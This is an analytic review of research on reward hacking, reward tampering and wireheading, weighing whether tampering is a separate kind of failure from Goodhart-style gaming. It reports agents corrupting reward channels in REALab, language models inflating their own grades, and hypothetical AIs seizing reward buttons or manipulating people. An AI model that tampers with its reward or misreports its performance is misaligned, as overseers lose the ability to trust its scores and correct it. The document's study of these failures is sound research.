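The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* similarly arranges the exploits of AI systems by where they act. The lowest level covers surface features that a reward model happens to score highly, such as length and politeness. Higher levels cover exploits of the judge, such as finding its blind spots, and then changes to tests, logs and observation channels. The survey predicts that exploitation will move up this scale as models become more capable. It places reward tampering near the top of the same scale, not on a separate one.

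*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives another reason to treat tampering as a special case. It notes that a reward function could in principle prohibit all tampering, if the state it evaluates captures tampering's effects. For example, the owners could withhold the bonus whenever the log's edit history shows a change. Rewriting the log would then be one more bad outcome that a better metric would have penalised, like making nails too big to use. In practice, though, this rule would be little use if the caretaker could also edit it.

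The caretaker's gradual descent makes the extreme-case argument look stronger than it is. In a simple chain from G through X to M, fully setting any variable below G cuts G off from M. The expected G was 0 whether somebody set the intermediary or the metric, with nothing in between. The descent is gradual because some acts also warm the room a little or mix honest records with false ones. The sharp break is between acts that improve the goal and acts that don't, and tampering and pure gaming are on the same side of it. So the argument does little to show that gaming shades into tampering by degrees, but it does support the claim that the causal graph has no natural boundary between them.

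### Every failure as a mistake about the diagram

The broadest causal account is *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, from the research group Convergence Analysis. In it, Mateusz claims that all Goodhart problems come from misunderstanding how three variables are causally related: the intervention (I), the target that somebody wants to improve (T), and the measure of that target (M). In the normal case, the intervention affects the target, which in turn affects the measure (I → T → M).

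A person can be wrong about this diagram in three ways. *Structure* is the set of variables and arrows. Researchers developed drugs against the amyloid plaques found in Alzheimer's disease, for instance, but the plaques may be only a symptom. *Function* is how one variable depends on another. Doctors advised parents to keep allergens away from small children to prevent allergies, but the advice had the opposite effect. *Randomness* is how the chance elements are distributed. Someone who greatly underestimates how often very severe accidents happen will prepare badly for them.

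The typology combines these with three ways of going wrong: the person may have learned the wrong diagram, learned the right one before the world changed, or made the diagram wrong by acting on it. The windmill builders who changed the wind belong in the last group. The combinations give nine possible kinds of failure, and none is specific to corrupted measurements. One of the examples does involve false records. In so-called blue zones, unusually many people supposedly live to a great age, but later evidence suggests that poor record keeping and fraud explain many of the reports. Mateusz lists this as a structural error, alongside the plaques.

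The typology is too general to help much in classifying tampering. Mateusz mostly doesn't discuss the measure, which is where tampering occurs. The post also translates the four older types into the new terms. Regressional Goodhart occurs when an intervention affects the measure directly as well as through the target, and causal Goodhart when, for example, the intervention isn't upstream of the target at all. By that rule, the same false log entry of 20 °C is regressional Goodhart if the caretaker heats the room to 16 °C and causal Goodhart if he leaves the heating off.

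It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a model which learns without taking account of the causal structure can end up with a metric misaligned with the goal. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi show this formally in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, and they distinguish three structures that produce the problem, including the familiar shared cause. Their result is about learners that are ignorant of the structure, so it may not cover tampering, since a tamperer may know the structure very well.

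### A dog that presses the barometer

In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton built a small simulation in which an agent interferes with an instrument out of that kind of ignorance. A dog going for a walk has to choose whether to wear its coat. It receives 8 points for going out in the sun without a coat, 4 for going out in the rain with one, and −8 if it chooses wrongly. The air pressure is high or low with equal probability in each period, and the weather follows it 90% of the time. The dog can't observe the pressure, but it can see a barometer that is right 90% of the time. It can also wait or press a button that makes the barometer read high, each at a penalty of one point.

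After a genuine high reading, the chance of sun is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so going out without a coat is worth 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12 points on average. After the dog presses the button, the chance of sun is still 50%, so going out without a coat is worth 0 points on average. The best plan is to wait for a genuine high reading.

Ashton trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and DQN, on the problem ten times each. A2C found the waiting plan every time and averaged 4.15 points. DQN learned every time to press the button when the reading was low and then go out without a coat, and it averaged 2.05. A dog that never touched the barometer and took its coat whenever the reading was low would average about 3.5. When the dog could see the pressure itself, DQN also learned to wait.

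In a second experiment, the pressure had a 75% chance of staying the same from one period to the next. DQN still learned to press the button in all ten runs, although in two of them it also took the current weather into account. DQN averaged 0.87 points, while A2C averaged 3.58.

DQN stores its past experiences and learns from batches of them. Ashton suggests that it went wrong because a stored high reading doesn't show whether the dog had just pressed the button, so the good walks that followed genuine high readings made the forced ones look promising too. A2C learns only from experience gathered under its current policy, which may have protected it. Ashton didn't test this explanation, and acknowledges that letting the dog observe its previous actions might solve the problem.

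Ashton classifies the problem as metric manipulation. It involves real interference with an instrument, but no adversary, deception or conflict of interest. The algorithm learned to behave as if a high reading brought sunshine, which is a clear case of causal Goodhart. However, the dog's reward depended on the real weather, so it lost points by pressing the button.

If the rules were changed so that the dog got 8 points whenever the barometer read high, pressing the button would be the right choice, and a dog that understood the weather perfectly would press it immediately. A better memory or causal model would correct the mistake Ashton's dog makes, but it would only help a dog under the new rule find the button sooner.

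### Who makes the mistake?

The example of the two dogs leads to a serious objection to the view. Manheim wrote in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that causal Goodhart "is always a mistake of understanding". A caretaker who rewrites the log has made no such mistake, because he knows that the entry won't warm the room and doesn't care. If causal Goodhart has to be an error, deliberate tampering seems to be something else.

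Manheim and Garrabrant are inconsistent on this point. In one passage they write that causal Goodhart requires neither uncertainty nor an incorrect understanding of the relationships, which allows for someone who tampers knowingly. A little later they attribute it to mistaken or missing understanding, or to a lack of foresight, which seems to exclude such a person.

The best reply is that the mistake can belong to the party who set the metric. The owners of the flats paid a bonus on the log because they assumed that the room determined what the log showed, and forgot that the caretaker's pencil could change it too. This fits the account in Manheim (2018). *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* renames the type "causal model failure" and says it involves acting on a model that gets the causal relationships wrong. Mateusz defines a Goodhart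 failure as a disappointing result after which people see that they should have intervened differently. The owners would see that, while the caretaker would be satisfied. The statement that no misunderstanding is needed would cover the owners even if they had known about the pencil but couldn't afford a lock.

So we can still classify the owners' failure as causal. The objection is stronger against using that classification to predict what the agent will do next. Someone who knows only that an agent has manipulated a metric can't tell whether teaching it more about the world would make it stop. They would also need to know what the agent's reward depends on.

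The causal view suggests one precaution that works without this information. In a comment on *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, a reader imagines an AI system that is meant to make people happy, is scored by an online questionnaire, and plans to hack the questionnaire. The reader proposes requiring the system to explain how each plan would cause the score to rise. A reviewer could then notice that the hack would raise the score without making anyone happier, even if the reviewer didn't understand the hack itself. The same check would catch gaming, such as a plan to survey people only on sunny holidays, so treating tampering and gaming alike is useful here. But the check depends on the system describing its plans honestly, and a system that gains from the hack has a reason not to.

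### Is a subtype enough?

Researchers who use the four types don't agree that tampering is causal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as its example of causal Goodhart. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and a language model can then raise its score with longer answers that are no better. The paper puts active manipulation of the proxy under adversarial Goodhart. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* tentatively does the same with wireheading, which it defines as a case where deceiving the principal is easier than achieving the goal. It then asks whether wireheading belongs in the same category as the case of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, where executives received bonuses for higher reported earnings and inflated the accounts. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria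 and Johns, 2026) applies the four types to the exploits of current AI agents and puts spoofed output under extremal Goodhart.

The adversarial label is compatible with the causal one, since it describes whose interests are involved, while the causal label describes what is done to the metric. Manheim replied to comments on the taxonomy that failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. The extremal label is harder to reconcile with the causal one. Belenky and colleagues define extremal Goodhart by its result, the point at which more optimisation makes the true outcome worse. Almost any successful tampering could meet that definition, whatever its mechanism. If careful readers of the same taxonomy can put tampering under three of its four headings, it does not obviously belong under "causal".

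The causal subtypes also differ considerably. In the worked example, setting a shared cause improved the goal by 2.5, while setting the metric did not improve it. If the owners know only that a failure is causal, they know not to rely on past correlations, but they need to know the subtype to tell whether their room is any warmer.

Supporters can accept this and still deny that tampering needs a fifth type, because one subtype can be more dangerous than the rest. Manheim takes much the same approach to multi-agent failures. He calls the classification of single-agent failures complete, then gives separate entries to "input spoofing", such as flooding a rating system with false reviews, and "goal co-option", which includes rewriting another system's reward function. In both, one party attacks another's system, so they don't quite match an agent that corrupts its own score. But they show that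 Manheim, who helped create the scheme, found it useful to separate false inputs from altered reward functions without adding a new basic type.

Metric manipulation, as it stands, is too broad to serve as a subtype for tampering, since it covers the bred cobras and Ashton's dog as well as the altered grades. A subtype for tampering would have to specify that somebody had altered the measurement channel. The graph U* → U ← W cannot show this, because W can be either a scoring program or a pit of snakes. Everitt and colleagues, by contrast, include influence on the reward process in their definition of reward tampering.

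## The view that tampering is a separate kind of failure

People who think tampering is a separate kind of failure start from the fact that it needs a different fix from gaming. A better metric can cure gaming, but somebody can still corrupt its measurement. For example, the British could have stopped people breeding cobras by paying for something else, such as fewer snakes in the streets. If people had been forging the count of snakes, no choice of what to pay for would have helped. If W can be either a scoring program or a pit of snakes, the graph leaves out this difference, which matters to whoever has to fix the problem.

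### Spilled bleach and a rigged scoreboard

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists Goodhart's law and "environmental embedding" as two of six separate sources of reward hacking. It uses "reward hacking" for any easy solution that maximises the formal objective but perverts the designer's intent. In its example of Goodhart's law, a designer notices that a cleaning robot uses more bleach the more it cleans, rewards it for using bleach, and finds that it pours the bleach down the drain. Environmental embedding arises because something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the reward, and an agent that can act widely enough in the world can act on that too. An agent playing a board game, for example, could tamper with the sensor that counts its score. The paper concludes that no implementation of an abstract objective can be perfectly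 faithful, because some sequences of actions will physically replace the implementation.

The other sources that Amodei and colleagues list are goals that the agent can only partly observe, complicated systems with more room for bugs, abstract concepts that a neural network has learned imperfectly, and feedback loops. For instance, an advertising program that shows popular adverts in larger type will make them more popular still. They add that feedback loops can count as a special case of Goodhart's law, but they don't say this of embedding.

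On its own, the list is weak evidence that tampering is a separate kind of failure. The six sources overlap, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses "Goodhart's law" only for a correlation that breaks down under strong optimisation. The paper appeared two years before Manheim and Garrabrant's broader definition. The list is also awkward to apply to a robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and closes its eyes. Amodei and colleagues put this under partly observed goals, though it looks like interference with a sensor.

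As one remedy, Amodei and colleagues suggest combining several rewards, either by building the same mathematical function several times in different hardware or by using several different proxies for the same informal goal. Three separate bleach meters would all reward the robot for emptying the bottle into the drain, while three different proxies running on one hacked computer would all report the maximum. Amodei and colleagues don't draw this contrast themselves, but it suggests that each version of the remedy protects against a different failure.

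### The conditions a designer relies on

Everitt and colleagues give the most careful definitions of tampering. They write the observed reward at time t and the intended reward as

R_t = R(S_t; Θ^R_t) and R*_t = R(S_t; Θ^R_*),

where Θ^R_t is the reward function that the system is running at that moment and Θ^R_* is the one the user intends. Both apply to the same state, so any gap between the two rewards comes from a difference between the functions.

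Users often have good reasons to change the running function, by correcting it or training it with feedback. A useful definition of tampering therefore cannot count every change. Everitt and colleagues base their definition on conditions that the user assumes, perhaps implicitly, will hold. The user also assumes that under these conditions the running function will match the intended one, either immediately or eventually. Typically, the agent must leave the source code alone and not interfere with the feedback. *Reward-function tampering* means influencing the running function by making some of the conditions fail. In the formal model, the conditions are a set of permitted combinations of state and action.

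On this view, an agent can also tamper by preventing a change, which the description "changing the reward function" would leave out. Suppose the thermometer in the flats reads two degrees too high, and an engineer is coming to recalibrate it. A caretaker who locks the engineer out has broken a condition the owners relied on, even though the thermometer is exactly as they installed it.

The definition of *input tampering* has the same form. It allows for an intended range because some variation is harmless. For example, a robot's camera shows something different whenever the robot turns its head. Both definitions therefore depend on what somebody intended, and critics of the distinction see this as the definitions' weak point.

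*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a blog post by the same group (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter), explains the difference between gaming and tampering with two routes on a causal diagram. One goes through the state of the world, as when an agent carries a diamond to where the user wants it, and the other goes through the parameters of the reward function. Users benefit from the state of the world but rarely from the parameters. Gaming works through the state of the world, as honest work does, but produces a state the designers didn't want, while tampering with the reward function works through its parameters, which honest work doesn't need to do.

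Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its observed reward. Such a goal requires a causal path from the agent's action through the event to the reward. The diagrams show whether that path exists, but a path doesn't guarantee the goal, so they can't show that a particular agent will tamper. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives every state the maximum reward has nothing to gain by altering it.

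### Indifference to the world

The short post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* divides the subject into four categories. It uses "embedded" to describe an agent that is part of the world it acts on.

| Type | What the agent does | Example | Where it can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Arranges the world so that the reward function scores it highly, against the designers' intention | A boat that circles to hit the same blocks | Anywhere |
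| Input tampering | Makes the reward function see what a good outcome would look like | Interfering with a sensor | Wherever the reward function sees only part of the world |
| Reward-function tampering | Changes its reward function | Meditation, in humans | Only with embedded agents |
| Wireheading | Changes the reward signal on its way to the learning algorithm | Setting the memory register that holds the reward | Only with embedded agents |

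The post's main claim is that an agent that games its specification is "caring about the real world in the wrong way", whereas the other three types are ways of not caring about the real world at all. "Caring" is a loose word for what a boat-racing program does, but the claim suggests a test that doesn't depend on psychology, which is whether changing the world changes the score. The boat's score collapses if somebody takes the blocks off the course, whereas the log that the caretaker has already filled in still shows 20 °C if the common room cools to 5 °C.

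The test gives sensible answers in some difficult cases. *Defining AI wireheading* describes a hypothetical AI whose reward depends on raising air pressure. Armstrong thinks the AI would clearly be wireheading if it set every barometer to a high reading, or if it built a small dome around each barometer and pumped in air. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide to raise the pressure would be a disaster, but not clearly wireheading. A rule about broken instruments would miss the domes, because the barometers inside them are reading correctly. The test catches the domes, because the pressure outside them could change without affecting the score, and it also catches the caretaker's pocket of warm air.

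But tampering can be partial. A caretaker who adds two degrees to every entry in the log has plainly falsified the record, yet his score still depends on the room's temperature, so he has a reason to heat the room to 18 °C. Indifference to the world therefore doesn't define tampering, although it is a common result and probably the most alarming one.

Embeddedness separates the last two rows of the table from the first two, because a program can tamper with its inputs even where nothing could touch its reward function. The fourfold split therefore doesn't divide cleanly between gaming and tampering, either. One commenter on the post would still group all three kinds of tampering together, arguing that a single change in how agents evaluate their plans would prevent them all. Another replied that this depends on what the agent has learned to value.

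### What a perfect reward function would leave

The main argument for a separate category is a thought experiment. Suppose designers write a reward function that gives every state of the world the score they would give it themselves. Gaming is then impossible by definition, because no state the designers dislike would score well, but the agent can still replace the function.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) puts the argument in practical terms. It proposes training a "reward model" on human feedback and using it to score an agent. In principle, people can stop the agent from gaming the model by improving the model, though the paper concedes that nobody knows whether this will work in practice, and that this may be the approach's greatest weakness. It describes an experiment with Atari games in which researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent against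 it. The agent's score from the model kept rising while its score in the game plummeted. A more accurate model would have prevented that. Tampering bypasses or changes the model, so making the model more accurate may not help. The designers might instead have to secure the software and hardware that run the model and the feedback that trains it.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which a better metric removes gaming. Let x be happiness and y be beauty, and let the true value of an outcome be x + y. Limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20, and neither x nor y can fall below zero. The best outcome has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Someone who can measure only happiness and maximises it ends up with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. If they started with both at 3, they reduce the total from 6 to 4.25. Adding beauty to the metric solves the problem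 because the metric then equals the true value.

Neth's model contains only features of the world, but a measurement channel is easy to add. Let the reported score be x + y + b, where b is whatever somebody has added to the record. Here the metric x + y is perfect, but raising b still raises the reported score. Doing so may even be more efficient than honest improvement, because producing happiness and beauty uses scarce resources and making a false entry may use almost none.

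In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) ran this thought experiment in a simulation. They distinguish two assumptions that reinforcement learning researchers usually make without stating them. Feedback is *accurate* if what the designer supplies represents what the designer wants, and *secure* if it reaches the agent unaltered. Gaming becomes possible when feedback is inaccurate, and tampering when it is insecure. In their simulation, feedback was accurate but not secure.

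Most simulators deliver the reward through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. REALab instead stores the reward as the distance between two blocks in the agent's own three-dimensional world, where the agent can push or carry them. Moving one block corrupts only the current reading, while moving the other shifts every later reading by a constant amount.

In one task the agent could collect small apples worth 1 point each, or stand on a sensor to unlock a door and reach a large apple worth 10. At every step a program calculated the true change in the score and set the blocks that gave the reward reading to match. The agent consistently ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around, because moving them changed the reading far more than any apple did. The reward function already reported the true score, so nobody could have improved it.

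The result shows that accurate feedback is not enough. It doesn't show how often tampering would occur elsewhere, because Kumar and colleagues built the platform to make tampering possible. In some experiments they had to adjust the distance between the blocks and the apples, because an agent that never came near the blocks couldn't learn what moving them would do. They also say they have no principled way to tell an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to keep its feedback working. But they can measure the difference between the value the program wrote and the value the agent read.

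A second agent in the same world learned from advice about how good each immediate action was. It mostly gathered apples as intended, but when gathering an apple brought it right next to a block, it tampered by picking the block up. Because its tampering depended on what was within reach, it is hard to describe this agent as either caring or not caring about the apples.

### Two meanings of "perfect"

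The argument is less convincing for input tampering. Everitt and colleagues also count it as a kind of gaming, with good reason, and this looks like a damaging concession.

A reward function can depend on everything the agent has done and observed so far, not just on its latest observation. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed set of rules for choosing actions would reliably do the task, then there is a reward function of this kind that makes input tampering pointless by giving reward only as long as the agent has followed those rules. An agent that taped a picture to its camera would have broken the rules and would get no reward. Amodei and colleagues had already noted that some reward function over actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but that it is often far too complicated to use.

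So "a perfect reward function" can mean two things. It can mean a function that would give the right reward if its input were the true state of the world. The self-driving car's reward for reaching its destination may be perfect in this sense, but a fault in the GPS receiver will still make it give the wrong reward. The phrase can also mean a function that gives the right reward based on the information it actually gets, even when some of that information is false. A function like that rules out input tampering along with all other gaming.

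Everitt and colleagues admit that a reward function that rewards only one way of behaving is of little use, because it would be easier to program the behaviour directly. If the flats' owners could specify every movement the caretaker should make, they wouldn't need a thermometer. In practice, an engineer who finds that a car has exploited its GPS receiver will repair the receiver, and probably won't try to write a reward that accounts for the fault. But the reason for treating input tampering separately is now a practical one, and doesn't follow from the definitions.

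Reward-function tampering remains a problem even under the stricter meaning, because a function can't penalize anything after the agent has replaced it. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per day, and honest work earns 0.8. Over ten days, an honest agent earns 8. An agent that installs a function that always gives 1 might lose all of the first day's reward, if the old function detects the tampering in time, but it then earns 9 over the remaining days. With these numbers, the agent earns more by tampering whenever more than five days are left. The designers might deter it by allowing penalties far larger than any reward, but the old function could apply them only if it were still running when the evidence reached it.

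Supporters of the view can therefore reserve the separate category for attacks on the reward function and the reward signal, where the argument is strongest, and classify the lighter, the GPS fault and the picture on the lens as gaming. Or they can keep all of these cases together because the remedy for each is to protect the channel.

### A model that marks its own work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, choose the broader category and give it a formal criterion. They call an action *task-focused* if it affects what the reward function observes only by changing the state of the world. In symbols, an action a is task-focused if

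O(o | s′, a) = O(o | s′),

where s′ is the state that results and o is the observation. Once somebody knows the resulting state, knowing which action led to it tells them nothing more about what the reward function will see. Heating the common room passes. If the room is at 20 °C, the log will show 20 however it got warm. Rewriting the log fails, because a room at 14 °C produces an entry of 20 only if the caretaker has been at work with a pencil. (This takes the log to be no part of the "state", a choice that somebody has to make.) Africa and Ting define wireheading as choosing an action that fails the criterion in order to exploit the way observations arise.

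They then prove a short result about when an agent will do it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward k steps in the future counts for γ^k as much as one now, with γ at least 0 and less than 1. They assume that

- one wireheading action, a_w, always brings the maximum expected reward of 1;
- no task-focused action can expect more than r_task, which is less than 1;
- a_w is available in every state.

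An agent that repeats a_w forever collects 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is the highest possible total because it earns the maximum reward at every step. An agent that spends the first step on the task collects at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). This is lower by 1 − r_task, which is greater than zero, so wireheading is always the better choice. For example, if γ is 0.9 and the best honest work earns 0.8, wireheading throughout earns 10, while starting with one honest step earns at most 9.8.

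The proof is correct, but it never uses the fact that a_w acts on the measurement channel. If a boat could earn full marks at any moment by hitting blocks, the same subtraction would show that it should hit blocks. The lemma identifies conditions under which cheating beats honest work, whether or not the cheating involves tampering, so the case for a separate category depends on the criterion.

To test the prediction, Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference summary. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. After every round, the training algorithm made outputs more likely if their reward was above the recent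 average and less likely if it was below.

The runs differed in where the reward came from. In the *Control* condition, the model gave an answer and its reward was the true score. In *Honest*, the model also graded its own answer, but its reward was still the true score. In *Selfgrade*, the reward was the grade the model gave itself.

In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward for summaries rose quickly to about 0.95, while their true score stayed at about 0.05. In the Control condition, the reward and the true score were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure *grade inflation* as the average grade minus the average true score. For summaries, it was about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest. For film reviews, it was about 0.20 in Selfgrade. In Honest, it was close to zero or negative for both film reviews and arithmetic.

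The comparison between Honest and Selfgrade is the valuable part of the design. A large gap between grades and true scores doesn't prove that a model has learned to exploit its reward, because models can be overconfident without any incentive, as the figure of 0.55 shows. Control can't separate overconfidence from exploitation because it produces no grades. Honest and Selfgrade use the same two-step prompt and ask for the same grade, so the extra 0.37 of inflation on summaries must come from letting the grade determine the reward.

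The experiment is less informative about whether models would inflate their grades rather than write better summaries if both raised their reward. When Africa and Ting tied the reward to the grade, they also stopped rewarding the true score. Nothing in a Selfgrade model's answer could affect its reward, so training did not reinforce good summaries. Part of the extra inflation may therefore reflect worse summaries. Rewarding the average of the true score and the grade would have given the model the choice the lemma describes, because it could have raised its reward in either way.

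The same gap in the design affects Africa and Ting's interpretation of Mistral's results. In the Selfgrade condition, Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got about 75% of the answers right. They suggest that a capable model may treat work and wireheading as two sources of reward to add together. But right answers earned nothing in this condition, so it seems simpler to suppose that Mistral could already do most of the arithmetic and that training on its own grades did little to change that.

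Africa and Ting also suggest that ambiguous tasks encourage wireheading, because honest work is less certain to succeed. The sizes of the gaps between grades and true scores are weak evidence for that. Grades can't exceed 1, so a model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can inflate its grades by at most 0.20, while a model with a true score of 0.05 can inflate them by up to 0.95. ROUGE scores also tend to be low even for decent summaries, so fair grades would look overconfident.

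Africa and Ting acknowledge that their study was small, with two models of seven to eight billion parameters, and that the manipulation was simple. The models didn't have to find a sensor or break into a scoring program, because the experiment asked them to report their own grades. Larger models might not inflate their grades, or might do it more subtly. Africa and Ting also warn that a model which understands its situation might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, to influence whether people deploy it.

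Still, the experiment supports their main reason for separating wireheading from other reward hacking, which is that the two need different solutions. The extra inflation vanished when the grade no longer controlled the reward, without any improvement to the definition of a good summary.

### A separate member of which family?

Still, Africa and Ting call wireheading a subset of reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) likewise treats avoiding reward tampering as one of three challenges within specification gaming, along with capturing what people mean by a task and avoiding mistaken assumptions about the world. It may seem odd to call tampering separate when even the researchers who draw the distinction put it inside a larger class.

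Most of this disagreement comes from using words in both a broad and a narrow sense. Krakovna and colleagues use "specification gaming" for any behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective but misses its purpose. Kumar and colleagues, who include several of the same people, use "gaming" in the same year for exploiting inaccurate feedback, and contrast it with tampering. Tampering can therefore be a kind of gaming in the broad sense and still differ from gaming in the narrow sense, and the two may need different remedies, as theft and fraud do.

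Whether all tampering counts as reward hacking depends on what is meant by the proxy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), the conference version of *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, defines reward hacking as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true one. If the proxy is the number that the agent receives, the REALab agent was hacking its reward, because that number stopped tracking apples. If the proxy is the function the designers wrote, it was perfect, so the agent's behaviour was not reward hacking.

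A more serious objection is that the perfect-reward argument separates tampering from gaming, which is consistent with the causal view that both are forms of causal Goodhart. Causal Goodhart can occur even with a perfect metric. If M had always equalled G exactly, setting M to 3 by hand would still leave the expected G at 0, as it did with the noisy metric. The category of metric manipulation therefore already covers the failure of a perfect metric, and a defender of the causal view can accept everything that happened in REALab without adding another category.

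This objection refutes the claim that tampering lies outside causal Goodhart, but the difference that the argument found still exists within metric manipulation. Breeding cobras and forging the count of cobras are both metric manipulation. If the British had been able to pay for the exact fall in the number of wild snakes, breeding would have earned nothing, but forging would have earned as much as before. Accuracy and security can also fail independently. The boat race had secure but inaccurate feedback, REALab had accurate but insecure feedback, and a badly designed system on an open network could easily have neither accuracy nor security. Security therefore looks more like a second question to ask about any metric, whichever of the four types the failure belongs to, than a fifth type.

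The two questions are easiest to keep apart when a machine does the measuring. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a navigation system that aims to satisfy its users. It can give them good directions, or it can nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach. They see no clear line between satisfying the users' preferences and influencing them. For a similar assistant, Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the true reward as the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation. An assistant that hooks people on addictive games to make them easier to please has then corrupted its feedback. But someone applying that definition still has to decide which influences on a person count as manipulation, and can't determine this from the system's wiring diagram.

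## The view that the line between world and measurement depends on the observer

Even for a machine, a wiring diagram may not settle where the instrument ends and the world it measures begins, because whoever draws the diagram has already decided which components belong to each. Physics doesn't determine that choice. A thermometer exchanges heat with the air just as the table next to it does. People who hold this view conclude that "tampering" is a label designers give to some of an agent's actions because of what they wanted from the agent, and that nobody could find tampering by studying the machinery alone.

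### Agents without fixed channels

The view owes much to research on *embedded agency*, the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the subject with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns button presses into pictures. He doesn't have to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is smaller than it, is made of the same materials, and can change herself. She also has no well-defined input or output channels.

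Most theory describes agents like Alexei. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, giving more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI can influence the observations and rewards that the environment sends back, but in the model it cannot cut or reroute the channel that carries them. A real robot's reward channel isn't protected in this way, because the cable that carries the reward is in the same building as the robot's arm.

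Later formal work still has to specify where the channels are. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies versions of AIXI that predict their own actions the same way they predict everything else. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) puts agent and environment together in one "universe" that generates both sides of the exchange. Both papers write history as a sequence of actions and percepts (what the agent receives), so somebody has to decide which physical events count as actions and which as percepts.

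Demski and Garrabrant discuss Goodhart's law as a problem of delegation, in which one agent builds a more capable successor and wants it to pursue the builder's goals. Optimisation enlarges small differences between what the builder asked for and what the builder wants. They expect the four types to appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial as optimisation gets stronger.

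Demski and Garrabrant discuss wireheading separately, and write that "anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." Suppose programmers press a button whenever AIXI does something they like. AIXI would then get more reward by taking control of the button than by working out what they like. The programmers might build the button into a box inside the agent and have the box punish any attempt to modify it, but an agent that understood this would still have a reason to take over the box. If the agent instead runs its plans past the box before acting, the box will reject plans to hack it. The agent might then drug the people whose wishes it is supposed to satisfy, so that they want nothing but the drug.

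They leave the classification open. It might be extremal Goodhart, because wireheading and manipulation are outliers that appear only among very high-scoring options. It might be causal, because intervening breaks a correlation between the method of teaching values and the behaviour it should produce. Or it might be a fifth type, "something all its own". Garrabrant helped to devise the four types, so his uncertainty is some evidence that they don't obviously cover the case. The example also suggests why the line between world and measurement is hard to draw. The attack's target moves from a button to a box to a person, and these share no physical feature, only the fact that somebody chose each of them to stand for what the designers wanted.

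### One grid with two descriptions

Everitt and colleagues concede something similar about a much simpler world. In one version of their rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent's reward is

a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area).

Two floor tiles store the values of a and b. Each value is either +1 or −1, and it flips when the agent stands on the tile. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the right settings are a = 1 and b = −1. The program starts with the wrong settings, but a user in the grid corrects them if the agent comes by. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, the correct settings give a reward of 1 − 2 = −1. Setting both values to +1 gives 3, so an ordinary reward-maximising agent does best by doing that and then collecting everything.

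Everitt and colleagues call this reward-function tampering, but they say nobody could identify it in a standard Markov decision process, which describes the world only by its states, the available actions, the chances of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. Somebody has to add that the two tiles are the reward function and that the agent wasn't supposed to walk round the user.

A change of notation shows why. Let S be the position of everything in the grid and Θ the setting of the tiles, so that the reward is R(S; Θ). Now call the pair S⁺ = (S, Θ) the state, and define

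R⁺(S⁺) = R(S; Θ).

R⁺ never changes, and every transition and reward is the same as before. On this description, the agent that steps on the tiles has left its reward function alone and moved to a high-reward state, which is gaming. If the tiles were switches in a puzzle game, stepping on them would be good play.

In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents received a signal for relieving a need and could reset that signal themselves. In both tasks, agents trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, ended with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, although solving it would have earned more reward. The paper calls this wireheading. But a modest penalty for resetting the signal was enough to get the agents to solve the task, and designers might use the same fix for any unwanted move in a game.

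Whether anything has gone wrong can depend on what the designers wanted. In *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) imagines an AI whose reward depends on whether a human tester presses a button. The AI tricks the tester into pressing it, which looks like wireheading. But if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the designers want the button pressed so that the inspector will leave, then the same software, behaving the same way, is doing exactly what they wanted. Armstrong concludes that there is no natural category of wireheading, only wireheading relative to a goal.

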